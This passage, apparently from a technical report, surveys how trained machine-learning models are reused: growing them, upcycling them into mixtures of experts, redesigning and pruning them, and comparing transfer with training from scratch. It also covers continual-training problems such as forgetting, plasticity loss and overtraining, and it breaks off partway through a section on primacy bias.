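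In the main experiment, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion weights on about 600 billion tokens. They doubled its 28 layers to get 35 billion weights and trained it on another 300 billion tokens. Then they doubled the number of experts, which brought it to 70 billion weights, and trained it on 100 billion more tokens. The average test score rose from 58.6 to 62.0 and then 64.2. The final score was about three points higher than the 17-billion model reached when they kept training it, without enlarging it, up to the same total computation.

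Wang and colleagues also report that the grown model scored 10.6% higher than one trained from scratch. But they gave the from-scratch model only as much computation as the grown model used after its first enlargement, so the comparison again left out the computation used to train the original 17 billion weights. In a smaller test, they enlarged a model from 3 billion to 6 billion weights and gave the from-scratch model the same total computation. The enlarged model then performed about as well as the from-scratch one, slightly better in some runs and worse when the enlargement came very late. On this evidence, growth is a good way to use an existing model, but a developer who wants a large model gains little by training a small one first.

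Their comparison of methods favoured new layers over new experts. Du and colleagues had earlier found that adding layers also worked better than widening them, according to *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025). Other teams have grown large models too, such as the 101-billion-weight FLM-101B in 2023, but Wang and colleagues note that these projects published little analysis. Their own 17-billion-weight model took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about one four-hundredth of what Moonshot used for K2.

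### Turning one network into many experts

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. A model with one feed-forward block per layer is called dense.

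"Upcycling" turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer copies each feed-forward block, say, eight times and adds a router with random weights. The copies, called experts, are identical at first, so the new model performs exactly as well as the old one whichever experts the router picks. The experts specialise as training continues.

Early results conflicted. By one team's findings, if a dense model had trained on 2 trillion tokens and its upcycled version on 0.4 trillion more, a fresh mixture would need 2.4 trillion to catch up. A team that included Olmo researchers found that fresh mixtures caught up much sooner. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, set out to explain the difference. They upcycled dense models of up to 1 billion weights and found that the final loss, *L*, followed this formula:

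L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

*D₁* is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, *D₂* is the number after upcycling, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger *D₁* lowers the loss at the start, but it also makes each additional token less useful because it appears in the exponent of *D₂*. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained block are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to become different from one another.

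They then considered a developer who trains a dense model on some number of tokens, upcycles it, and trains it on the same number again. For eight experts made from a model with 1 billion weights, the break-even point was about 4 billion tokens per stage. A mixture trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens would then do as well as the upcycled one after 8 billion, so the dense stage would have contributed nothing. With more tokens per stage, the mixture trained from scratch would do better. The break-even point falls as the models get bigger.

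Four billion tokens is very little training, so this is discouraging for anyone planning to make a large mixture this way. Liew and colleagues still recommend upcycling for someone who downloads a finished dense model and can afford only a short run. The developers of Skywork-MoE, a large upcycled model, had earlier suggested upcycling only if the budget is less than twice what the dense model cost. Both conclusions come from extrapolation or experience with particular models, and the formula is based on mixtures with at most 7 billion weights in total.

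### Changing the design of a finished model

Companies have been much more willing to redesign large models than to enlarge them. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek replaced the attention mechanism of its V3.1-Terminus model.

In ordinary attention, the network compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much work. The new mechanism adds a small component, the indexer, that scores all the earlier tokens for relevance. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, which is about one in 64 at the end of a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes little computation.

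DeepSeek could not just switch the new mechanism on, because an untrained indexer would pick tokens at random. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's technical report, describes a two-stage conversion. DeepSeek first left the old attention running, froze all the existing weights and trained only the indexer, using 2.1 billion tokens. The indexer learned to match the old attention, giving high scores to the tokens on which the model already relied most. DeepSeek then limited the attention to the tokens the indexer selected and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it could adapt to the restriction.

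The converted model did about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and in users' blind comparisons, and scored four points higher on an independent long-document test. It was also much cheaper to run on long texts. The conversion took a lot of training, about a sixth as many tokens as Olmo 3's first stage, but far less than a new model of that size would need. Others may also find the method useful. *LatentIndex* (2026) describes the same two stages with a different indexer on a smaller DeepSeek model.

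Moonshot gave Kimi K2 visual input to make K2.5. It attached a vision component to the language model, along with a small network that converts the component's output into the same form as the language model's token inputs. Like the language model, the vision component started from already trained weights, in this case those of a network called SigLIP. According to the paper *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot trained the vision component alone on a trillion tokens before the joint training on text, images and video.

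Moonshot first trained the combined model on sequences of 4,096 tokens. It lengthened these to 32,768 and then 262,144 in a last phase that used less than 5% as many tokens as the joint training. Extending context is among the most routine changes to a finished model because it needs few or no new weights, and the developer usually only has to adjust how the network represents each token's position and then train it on long documents.

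Changing the tokenizer is more disruptive, because the model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens that appear in both the old and new vocabularies can keep their lists, but new tokens need new ones. Developers often start a new token with the average of the lists for the old tokens that made it up. For example, a German word that the old tokenizer split into four pieces would start with the average of those four lists. The rest of the network is carried over unchanged, but it needs further training because text is now split differently.

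### Making a model smaller

Developers can also reverse growth. In the example with three neurons, a developer could delete *h₃*, restore *h₂*'s old weight of 6 and lose nothing. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) likewise counts pruning, which removes a network's least important connections, among the changes that preserve what the network does.

Real networks rarely contain exact duplicates, so heavy pruning does some damage. Distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the original, can repair much of it. Nvidia's Minitron method, from 2024, runs sample text through a model to estimate how much each part contributes, removes the parts that contribute least, and then applies distillation. Nvidia used it to shrink one of Meta's models from 8 billion weights to 4 billion. This is one of the more practical kinds of reuse, because a company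 that wants several sizes of a model can train the largest and cut the others from it.

### What still takes a fresh start

All these methods keep most of the old design. DeepSeek built its new attention to fit the unusual, compressed form in which the old model already stored information about earlier tokens, and might have chosen a different design if it had started from scratch. Net2Net's way of adding layers works only with certain kinds of neuron, and Ma and colleagues' theory covers changes in width but not in depth.

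Repeated growth is also largely untested. If each step should at most double a model's size, going from a billion weights to a trillion takes at least ten steps. Wang and colleagues took two steps, and Mallik and colleagues leave how to schedule a series of enlargements to future research.

Nobody has a general way to move what a model has learned into the weights of a completely different kind of network. In 2015, Chen and colleagues tried starting a new network from random weights and training its layers to predict the values inside the old one, which in principle would work for any pair of designs. It gave no worthwhile speedup, so they turned to copying neurons instead. A developer with a radically new design can still use distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Those outputs are better training material, but the new model is still trained from scratch.

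## When does starting from an existing model beat starting from nothing?

A hospital group with a large archive of medical text could use it to adapt a general model or to train a new model on that text alone. The new model would not be trained on irrelevant text such as football results or recipes, but it would have to learn ordinary grammar from documents such as discharge letters. Researchers compare the two options by training two copies of the same network design on the same target data, one starting from trained weights and the other from random weights.

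Whether starting from an existing model beats training from scratch depends mainly on how much target data there is. It also depends on how closely that data resembles the base model's training data, how large the model is, and whether the comparison includes the cost of the base model.

### How much data does a pretrained start replace?

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps, using characters of Python code as the unit. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python alone, and pretrained others on 24 billion characters of ordinary text before training them on Python.

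Suppose a pretrained model gets 300,000 characters of Python and reaches a certain loss. A model of the same size that starts from random weights needs more Python than that to reach the same loss. The extra amount is the "effective data transferred", *D_T*. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

*D_F* is the number of characters of Python that the pretrained model gets, and *N* is its number of weights, leaving out those that represent tokens and their positions. For models pretrained on ordinary text, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gives

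D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million

By the formula, pretraining on ordinary text was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or 470 times as much Python as the model was given. The formula is only approximate, and Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 times off their measured curves for the same example.

With ten times as much Python, *D_T* rises to only about 215 million characters, which is 72 times the amount of Python the model was given. As a developer's target data grows, the benefit of starting from a pretrained model shrinks relative to that data.

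Larger models benefit more from pretraining. Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies *D_T* by about 2.4, roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in Python data would. When Python data was limited, adding weights eventually stopped reducing the loss of models trained from scratch, but kept reducing the loss of pretrained models.

Pretraining also helps more when its data are similar to the data for the new task. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained some models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For these models, *k* was 210,000, α was 0.096 and β was unchanged. In the same example, *D_T* is about 550 million characters, nearly four times the amount after pretraining on text alone.

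Pretraining for longer doesn't fully make up for a poor match. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes the final loss with this formula:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

Here *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove. As *p* grows, the term with *A* shrinks towards zero, but *G*, the "transfer gap" between the pretraining and fine-tuning data, stays the same. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect.

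### When pretraining gets in the way

Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining sometimes hurt their smallest models. Models with about 1 million weights, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did better when they started from random weights. The pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" because the weights seem to get stuck where further training can't shift them.

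They used training settings chosen for models that start from scratch, and didn't try to fix the problem by adjusting them. They also warned that large models might behave differently. But newer experiments have found a milder form of the problem. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* examined continued pretraining on code and mathematics, as well as model growth, in more than 450 runs with small language models. As with upcycling, a base model that had trained for longer started ahead but gained less from each additional token. The pattern persisted with replay of the old data and when training resumed from a checkpoint made before the learning rate fell, so the usual remedies for forgetting don't seem to fix it.

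If a pretrained model's loss starts lower but falls more slowly, a model that started from random weights should eventually overtake it. In practice, this happens only if someone has enough target data to reach that point.

### Object detectors that caught up

In 2018, most people building an object detector started from a network that had learned to classify the 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested whether this was necessary. Its detectors had to find objects in a different collection, COCO, and draw boxes around them. Each detector's score, from 0 to 100, measures how well it found the right objects and how accurately it placed the boxes.

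Pretraining mostly made detectors quicker to train. After 180,000 training steps, a typical length at the time, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The pretrained detector had almost finished improving by 180,000 steps, so a comparison that ended there would have overstated how much pretraining improved accuracy.

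The researchers then repeated the test with fewer images:

| COCO images | Pretrained | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

On COCO, training from scratch stopped working somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. Results on another collection, PASCAL VOC, are consistent with this if we count labelled objects instead of images. VOC has 15,000 training images, and training from scratch still scored 77.6 against 82.7 for starting from an existing model. But a VOC image has 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO. VOC therefore has about 35,000 labelled objects, which is between the COCO sets of 3,500 images (about 25,000 objects) and 10,000 images (about 70,000).

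Similarity to the pretraining task also mattered here. ImageNet's labels name what is in a photograph but not where it is, and pretraining helped least on tasks that depend on exact position. When the detectors had to mark points on people's bodies, the one that started from random weights caught up with the pretrained one without extra training steps.

ImageNet is also small by later standards. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, notes that pretraining on a far larger set of Instagram photographs gave at best marginal gains on COCO. Another project pretrained on JFT, a set of 300 million images, and got significantly better results than with ImageNet. So a model trained from scratch may match one fine-tuned from a particular base model but still do worse than one fine-tuned from a better base.

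### Languages other than English

A language model for Portuguese can start from an English one, which has already learned much that isn't specific to English. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, tried this with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights. They continued its pretraining on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and trained another model of the same design from scratch on the same text. They tested both on 14 Portuguese tasks, scaling the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

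| Starting point | Total training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 120 billion tokens of Portuguese | 11.7 |
| Random weights | The same Portuguese text, twice | 14.9 |
| TinyLlama, unchanged | 1 trillion tokens of English | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama, continued in English | 2 trillion tokens of English | 20.9 |
| TinyLlama, continued in Portuguese | 1 trillion of English, then 120 billion of Portuguese | 27.1 |

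The English model did better in Portuguese than the models trained only on Portuguese. Half of the tasks are translations of English ones, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, which may have helped it. But further training in Portuguese helped much more than further training in English. An extra trillion tokens of English added 3.5 points, while 120 billion tokens of Portuguese added 9.7.

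Training from scratch can produce a better model than adapting an existing one when there is enough text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 billion weights in each of eight languages, starting some from random weights and others from a multilingual base model. The adapted models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

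That is about as much Portuguese text as is openly available. Almeida and colleagues' collection has about 125 billion tokens, and the largest other collection they list has 160 billion. For languages with less text than Portuguese, a model trained from scratch would rarely have enough data to catch up with one built on an existing model.

The crossover also depends on the model's size and on how the base was trained. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach it grows as *N*^1.65, where *N* is the number of parameters. Since compute is 6*ND*, where *D* is the number of training tokens, the tokens needed grow as *N*^0.65, so a model ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as many before training from scratch did better. The base in these tests covered many languages, with 5% of its training text in English and 1.4% in each of the other languages tested. They warn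 that a base with a different mix or longer training would have a different crossover. They also compared only the loss, which doesn't always predict how well a model does a task.

### Medicine and finance

PubMedBERT, which Microsoft researchers trained from scratch on medical abstracts and released in 2020, is probably the best-known specialist model to beat adapted ones. It did slightly better on medical language tests than BioBERT and other models that had started from Google's BERT. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), PubMedBERT's makers thought the main problem with adaptation was vocabulary. A model that continues from BERT normally keeps BERT's tokenizer, which breaks many medical terms into fragments. Training from scratch lets the developer choose a vocabulary that keeps those terms whole.

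The same paper describes a less favourable result for training from scratch in French. DrBERT's developers trained it from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text. CamemBERT-bio, which was adapted from a general French model using a smaller collection, was competitive with DrBERT at a fraction of the cost.

PubMedBERT had both new weights and a new vocabulary, so its success doesn't show which one mattered. He, Frei and Schmitt (2026), in *The Word and the Way*, separated the two in German. They trained three models on the same 13.5 gigabytes of medical text, for the same number of steps:

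- The first started from GeistBERT, a general German model that Scheible-Schmitt and Frei (2025), in *GeistBERT*, had themselves made by continuing an older one.
- The second started from random weights but kept GeistBERT's vocabulary.
- The third started from random weights and had a new medical vocabulary.

The second model beat the first on four of five tests, so the fresh weights seem to have helped even without a new vocabulary. The medical vocabulary made the model even better at finding drugs, diagnoses and treatments in doctors' letters, but worse at sorting documents into categories.

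This is weaker evidence for training from scratch than it seems. By far the largest gap was on a test of assigning disease codes to summaries of animal experiments, where the second model scored 89.2 and the first 76.0. GeistBERT scored 80.7 on that test without any medical pretraining, which suggests that something went wrong with the first model in particular. The published results also contain identical rows of figures for different models, so small differences are not very reliable.

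All of these models are small. GeistBERT has 126 million weights, and the three German medical models each trained on their text roughly a hundred times over. Training from scratch should do best when a small model trains for a very long time on its target data.

A specialist collection of text can be too small to train today's larger models from scratch. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, to German medicine using a collection of 9.5 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 500 million weights from scratch, the size of the smallest one they adapted. They did not train any models from scratch, and there would have been little point in doing so at the larger sizes.

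Adapting eight general models to medicine closed part of the gap between each one and the next larger general model, and the bigger adapted models closed more of it. But the models picked up medical style before they gained much medical knowledge. When another AI model judged their answers, they made 90% of their eventual gains after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On health conversations scored against criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight ended up better than they had started. A hospital's realistic alternative to adapting a model may therefore be to use a larger one unchanged.

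In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on about half financial and half general text. Within the year OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, was scoring higher on several of the public finance tests that Bloomberg had used. This was not a controlled comparison, because GPT-4 was trained with far more computation and nobody adapted a general model of BloombergGPT's size on Bloomberg's data. But it shows a disadvantage of training from scratch that controlled experiments leave out. General models keep improving after a company has finished training its own, and a company that adapts an existing model can switch to a better one when it appears.

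### Brain recordings and particle physics

Models of text have an advantage in these comparisons because nearly every kind of writing shares something with every other. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG) vary widely between people and between sets of equipment, so it was less obvious that training on one collection would help with the next.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 pretrained models with 25 models designed for particular tasks, across 57 tasks. The pretrained models did better on most of them. To check whether this was only because of their designs, the researchers also trained the same designs from random weights on each task's labelled data. Pretraining still helped, both early in training and in the final result.

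Unlike in the Python experiments, the benefit of pretraining became larger and more consistent as the amount of labelled data grew. This may be because even the larger EEG datasets are too small for training from scratch to catch up. The smallest labelled datasets may also have too few examples for a pretrained model to adapt to the task. Larger models weren't reliably better, but more pretraining data helped when the model design stayed the same.

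Physicists have run similar tests on jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared training from scratch with four choices of pretraining data, at twelve model sizes and with five runs of each. Pretraining on a mix with extra simulations of hypothetical new physics gave a lower loss than training from scratch at all twelve sizes, and the larger models gained most.

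*Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) also found that making models larger helped mainly when they were pretrained. The task was to identify jets produced by a particle called the top quark. Most pretrained models improved as they got larger, but models that started from random weights barely did. The exception was a group pretrained only to generate jets, which improved almost as little as the models without pretraining. The kind of pretraining can therefore matter as much as whether a model is pretrained at all.

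### Who pays for the base?

Most of these comparisons treat the base model as free. With the cost of the base included, adaptation often looks much less impressive.

In computer vision, He, Girshick and Dollár found that an object detector trained from random weights could match one that started from ImageNet pretraining, after roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning took together. Pretraining a network for only one detector would therefore have saved almost no computation.

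The Portuguese comparison was even less equal. Continuing TinyLlama on 120 billion tokens took about 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6*ND* formula, the same as the shorter run from scratch. But TinyLlama's original training had already taken about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the continued model, which won, used more than nine times as much computation in total as the model trained from scratch. To match that, the model trained from scratch would have needed nine passes through the Portuguese text. Its second pass added 3.2 points, and later passes would probably have added less.

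A fairer test would have trained a model from random weights on the English and Portuguese text together. Almeida and colleagues did not run that test, but when Ibrahim and colleagues made a similar comparison, the models they continued training only matched the ones trained from scratch. If this holds more widely, an existing model's weights are valuable mainly because they have already been trained on a lot of data. A developer with the same data and enough computation could then get equally good results from random weights.

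How much of the base's cost to count depends on who else uses it. Ma and colleagues found that their savings from enlarging small models also shrank when they included the cost of the base. They argue that counting the full cost makes sense only if the developer trained the base solely to enlarge it and used it once. Thousands of companies can share a published model, so each one's share of the cost is close to nothing. A frontier company can also spread the cost of a base over several products, but it has to train that base itself if no published model is good enough to start from.

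## What goes wrong when the same model is trained again and again?

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model twice, first on one large dataset and then on another. Extending one model indefinitely would mean training it dozens or hundreds of times, and problems that are minor in one round could build up. Developers already have workable remedies for forgetting and outdated knowledge. But models can also become slower to learn, easier to damage, and stuck with habits from their early training, and nobody has yet shown a full remedy for these problems in large language models.

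### Forgetting old abilities

New training can overwrite a model's old abilities because the same weights store everything it has learned, and a loss computed only on the new text doesn't penalize forgetting the rest.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. It kept all four abilities when the researchers replayed examples of the earlier tasks.

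Replay changes what training tries to minimise:

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

*L_new* is the loss on the new data, *L_replay* is a loss on the old data, and λ sets how much the old data counts. The usual choice for *L_replay* is the ordinary prediction loss. Marek and colleagues got better results by penalising any change in the model's probabilities on old text. For each position in the text, the penalty is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of

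p_old × log(p_old / p_new)

This is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. It amounts to distillation, with a frozen copy of the old model as the teacher.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why replay works so well. Adding old data shifts the point at which training settles to one where the model retains the old facts. Replay also saves time, because it let Marek and colleagues train with a high learning rate, and so in fewer steps, with little forgetting.

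The drawback is that the model has to process old text as well as new. Most methods pick the old text at random, which wastes computation on material the model has retained well. *When to Review* (2026) proposes choosing old examples the way flashcard programs do, by tracking when each one is due for review.

### Replay when the original data is secret

Replay is easy for a developer that has the original data, but most open-weight models are released without it. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model adapted from an exception, Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers could mix some of that data into their own, along with new examples that Nemotron had generated.

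A language model can generate a substitute for its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama that had already been trained as an assistant. They gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text that looked like pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes in its probabilities on the generated text. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

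Public text from Olmo 3's training data worked just as well with this penalty. But when the researchers trained Llama to predict the Olmo text in the ordinary way, without the penalty, it forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because it had another unfamiliar body of text to learn.

So secrecy doesn't rule out replay, though it adds some computation because the developer has to generate text and run the old model on it. The harder problem is that the generated text could easily miss rare skills, and three general tests wouldn't reveal that.

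Another method reduces forgetting without using any old text. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting is concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score tokens that rarely appear in the new data. For example, when a model trains on Korean, English tokens are seldom the right answer, so the updates mostly lower their scores. The method is a one-line change to the training program, and it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. Combining it with replay removed about 80% in a Qwen model learning Korean.

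Replay stops working when a model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite studies estimating that a language model can store about two to four bits per weight. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly in English, and then trained it on Spanish. Every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with the penalty. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing any English.

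Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, so it is much closer to the second case. But a developer who kept adding knowledge to one model would eventually have to enlarge it, and repeated enlargement is largely untested. Apart from the Llama test, these experiments used small models, mostly with no more than 46 million weights, and usually added only one new task.

### Keeping a model up to date

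A model's knowledge ends at the cutoff date of its training data. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether regular updates could replace retraining from scratch, using 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens from each later one. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with cutoff dates roughly two years apart, each on all the snapshots up to its cutoff.

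The updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens in total, while the seven retrained models together used 1.16 trillion, so retraining took 2.6 times as much computation as updating. In the best overall recipe, half of the tokens in each monthly update came from earlier months, and the peak learning rate fell over the years.

The table compares this recipe with retraining and with updating without replay. The first four rows show how much higher the loss was than the last retrained model's, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 means perplexity was about 8.5% higher.

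| Test | Updated, no replay | Updated with replay | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Average score on 22 general tasks (higher is better) | 49.6 | 49.3 | 50.6 |

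With replay, the updated model did about as well as the retrained ones on old web pages. It did better on current pages, because a retrained model could be up to two years out of date. It scored 1.3 points lower on the general tasks.

The two programming libraries illustrate why no single training recipe was best in every case. NumPy is old, so replaying early web pages helped the model retain knowledge of it. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replay used up some of the training on pages too old to mention it.

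As in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, the saving depends on someone wanting a current model at every step. The last retrained model got its higher general score with 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model had used by then. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the retrained model on older pages, even with replay.

Some researchers want to let a model update itself while it is in use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights works out which of them to change. The researchers gave it a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did this better. Downes thinks the paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. But repairing a fault is a much narrower task than absorbing years of new information without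 losing the old.

### Becoming slower to learn

A model that remembers everything can still become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell photographs of two things apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 training images. The tasks didn't get harder, so a network that could still learn should have kept scoring about the same.

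Early on, the best networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. In another experiment, the researchers added classes to an image classifier five at a time. The continually trained network was more accurate than networks trained from scratch at first, but fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100.

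Many neurons in the networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near-duplicates. The weights had also grown large. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, which allow training to proceed in many different directions. These networks gradually lost that variety over long training.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some of the variety back. It trains the network as usual but also keeps a running score, *u*, of how much each neuron contributes:

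u_new = 0.99 × u_old + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

Here *h* is the neuron's current output and the *w*'s are its outgoing weights. A neuron scores low if it rarely outputs much or if its outgoing weights are small. Every so often, the program picks the neuron with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new neuron from changing the network's output at first. They also give it a score of zero, so the program protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

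In a layer of 512 neurons with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, the program replaces only about one neuron every 200 steps. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the experiment with added classes. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases.

Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since looked for plasticity loss in small ones, with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then began the cycle again with fresh English text. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese.

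At first, training on other languages made most of the models quicker to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower, though the effect was small. The larger ones lasted longer, following this rough formula:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

*T* is the number of 5-billion-token rounds before learning starts to slow, and *P* is the number of weights, excluding those that represent tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train about 1.8 times as long before learning starts to slow. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one the size of Olmo 3, it gives about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Olmo 3's main pretraining run used. The Olmo 3 figure is an extrapolation to a model a hundred times larger than any in the experiment.

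Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of data are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined weight growth, inactive neurons and unusual attention patterns as possible causes, but none consistently matched the slowdown. They didn't test continual backpropagation or any other remedy. Language models can lose plasticity, but nobody has shown how serious the loss is at the sizes companies use or whether the remedies for image networks would fix it.

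### Becoming easier to damage

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied copies of OLMo-1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 with about 1 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy saved at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following than the copy saved at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the copy saved at 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining brought no overall gain after fine-tuning.

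These copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. Again, the same fine-tuning did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did adding random noise to the weights.

They explain this with a simplified network that learns one feature of its data at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength *s* lowers the loss by *s*². But noise can then damage that feature, which raises the loss by at least *c* × *s*, where *c* depends on the amount of noise and the width of the network. Suppose *c* is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds about 1 through damage, so the loss falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by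 only 0.09 and adds at least 0.15. Once only weak features are left to learn, further pretraining makes the network perform worse after that amount of noise is added.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, as does penalizing large changes to the original weights. Both can also limit how well the model learns the new task, and so can replay in extreme cases. When Marek and colleagues used a strong penalty to prevent forgetting, their most heavily pretrained small models failed to reach the target loss on the new data.

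This is mainly a warning for people who adapt small models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in models with 7 billion weights, which they tested at up to 3 trillion training tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may have the same problem after more training, and developers who kept training a model without enlarging it would bring it steadily closer to that point.

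### Habits from early training

What a model learns first can also limit what it learns later, an effect called primacy bias. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in reinforcement learning in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer.

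They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves only 5% of the time will therefore almost certainly count as solved after 128 attempts. When coverage shrinks, the model has almost stopped finding some answers it used to find occasionally.

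Coverage shrank in the pretrained network, even when all the digits were equally common during reinforcement learning, but not in a network that started from random weights. Training mostly on the rare digits helped the pretrained network at first, but the network then began to forget the common ones. The more uneven the pretraining data was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

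The researchers found a similar pattern in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the model could solve them, ran reinforcement learning on different selections, and measured coverage over 128 attempts on three other sets of problems:

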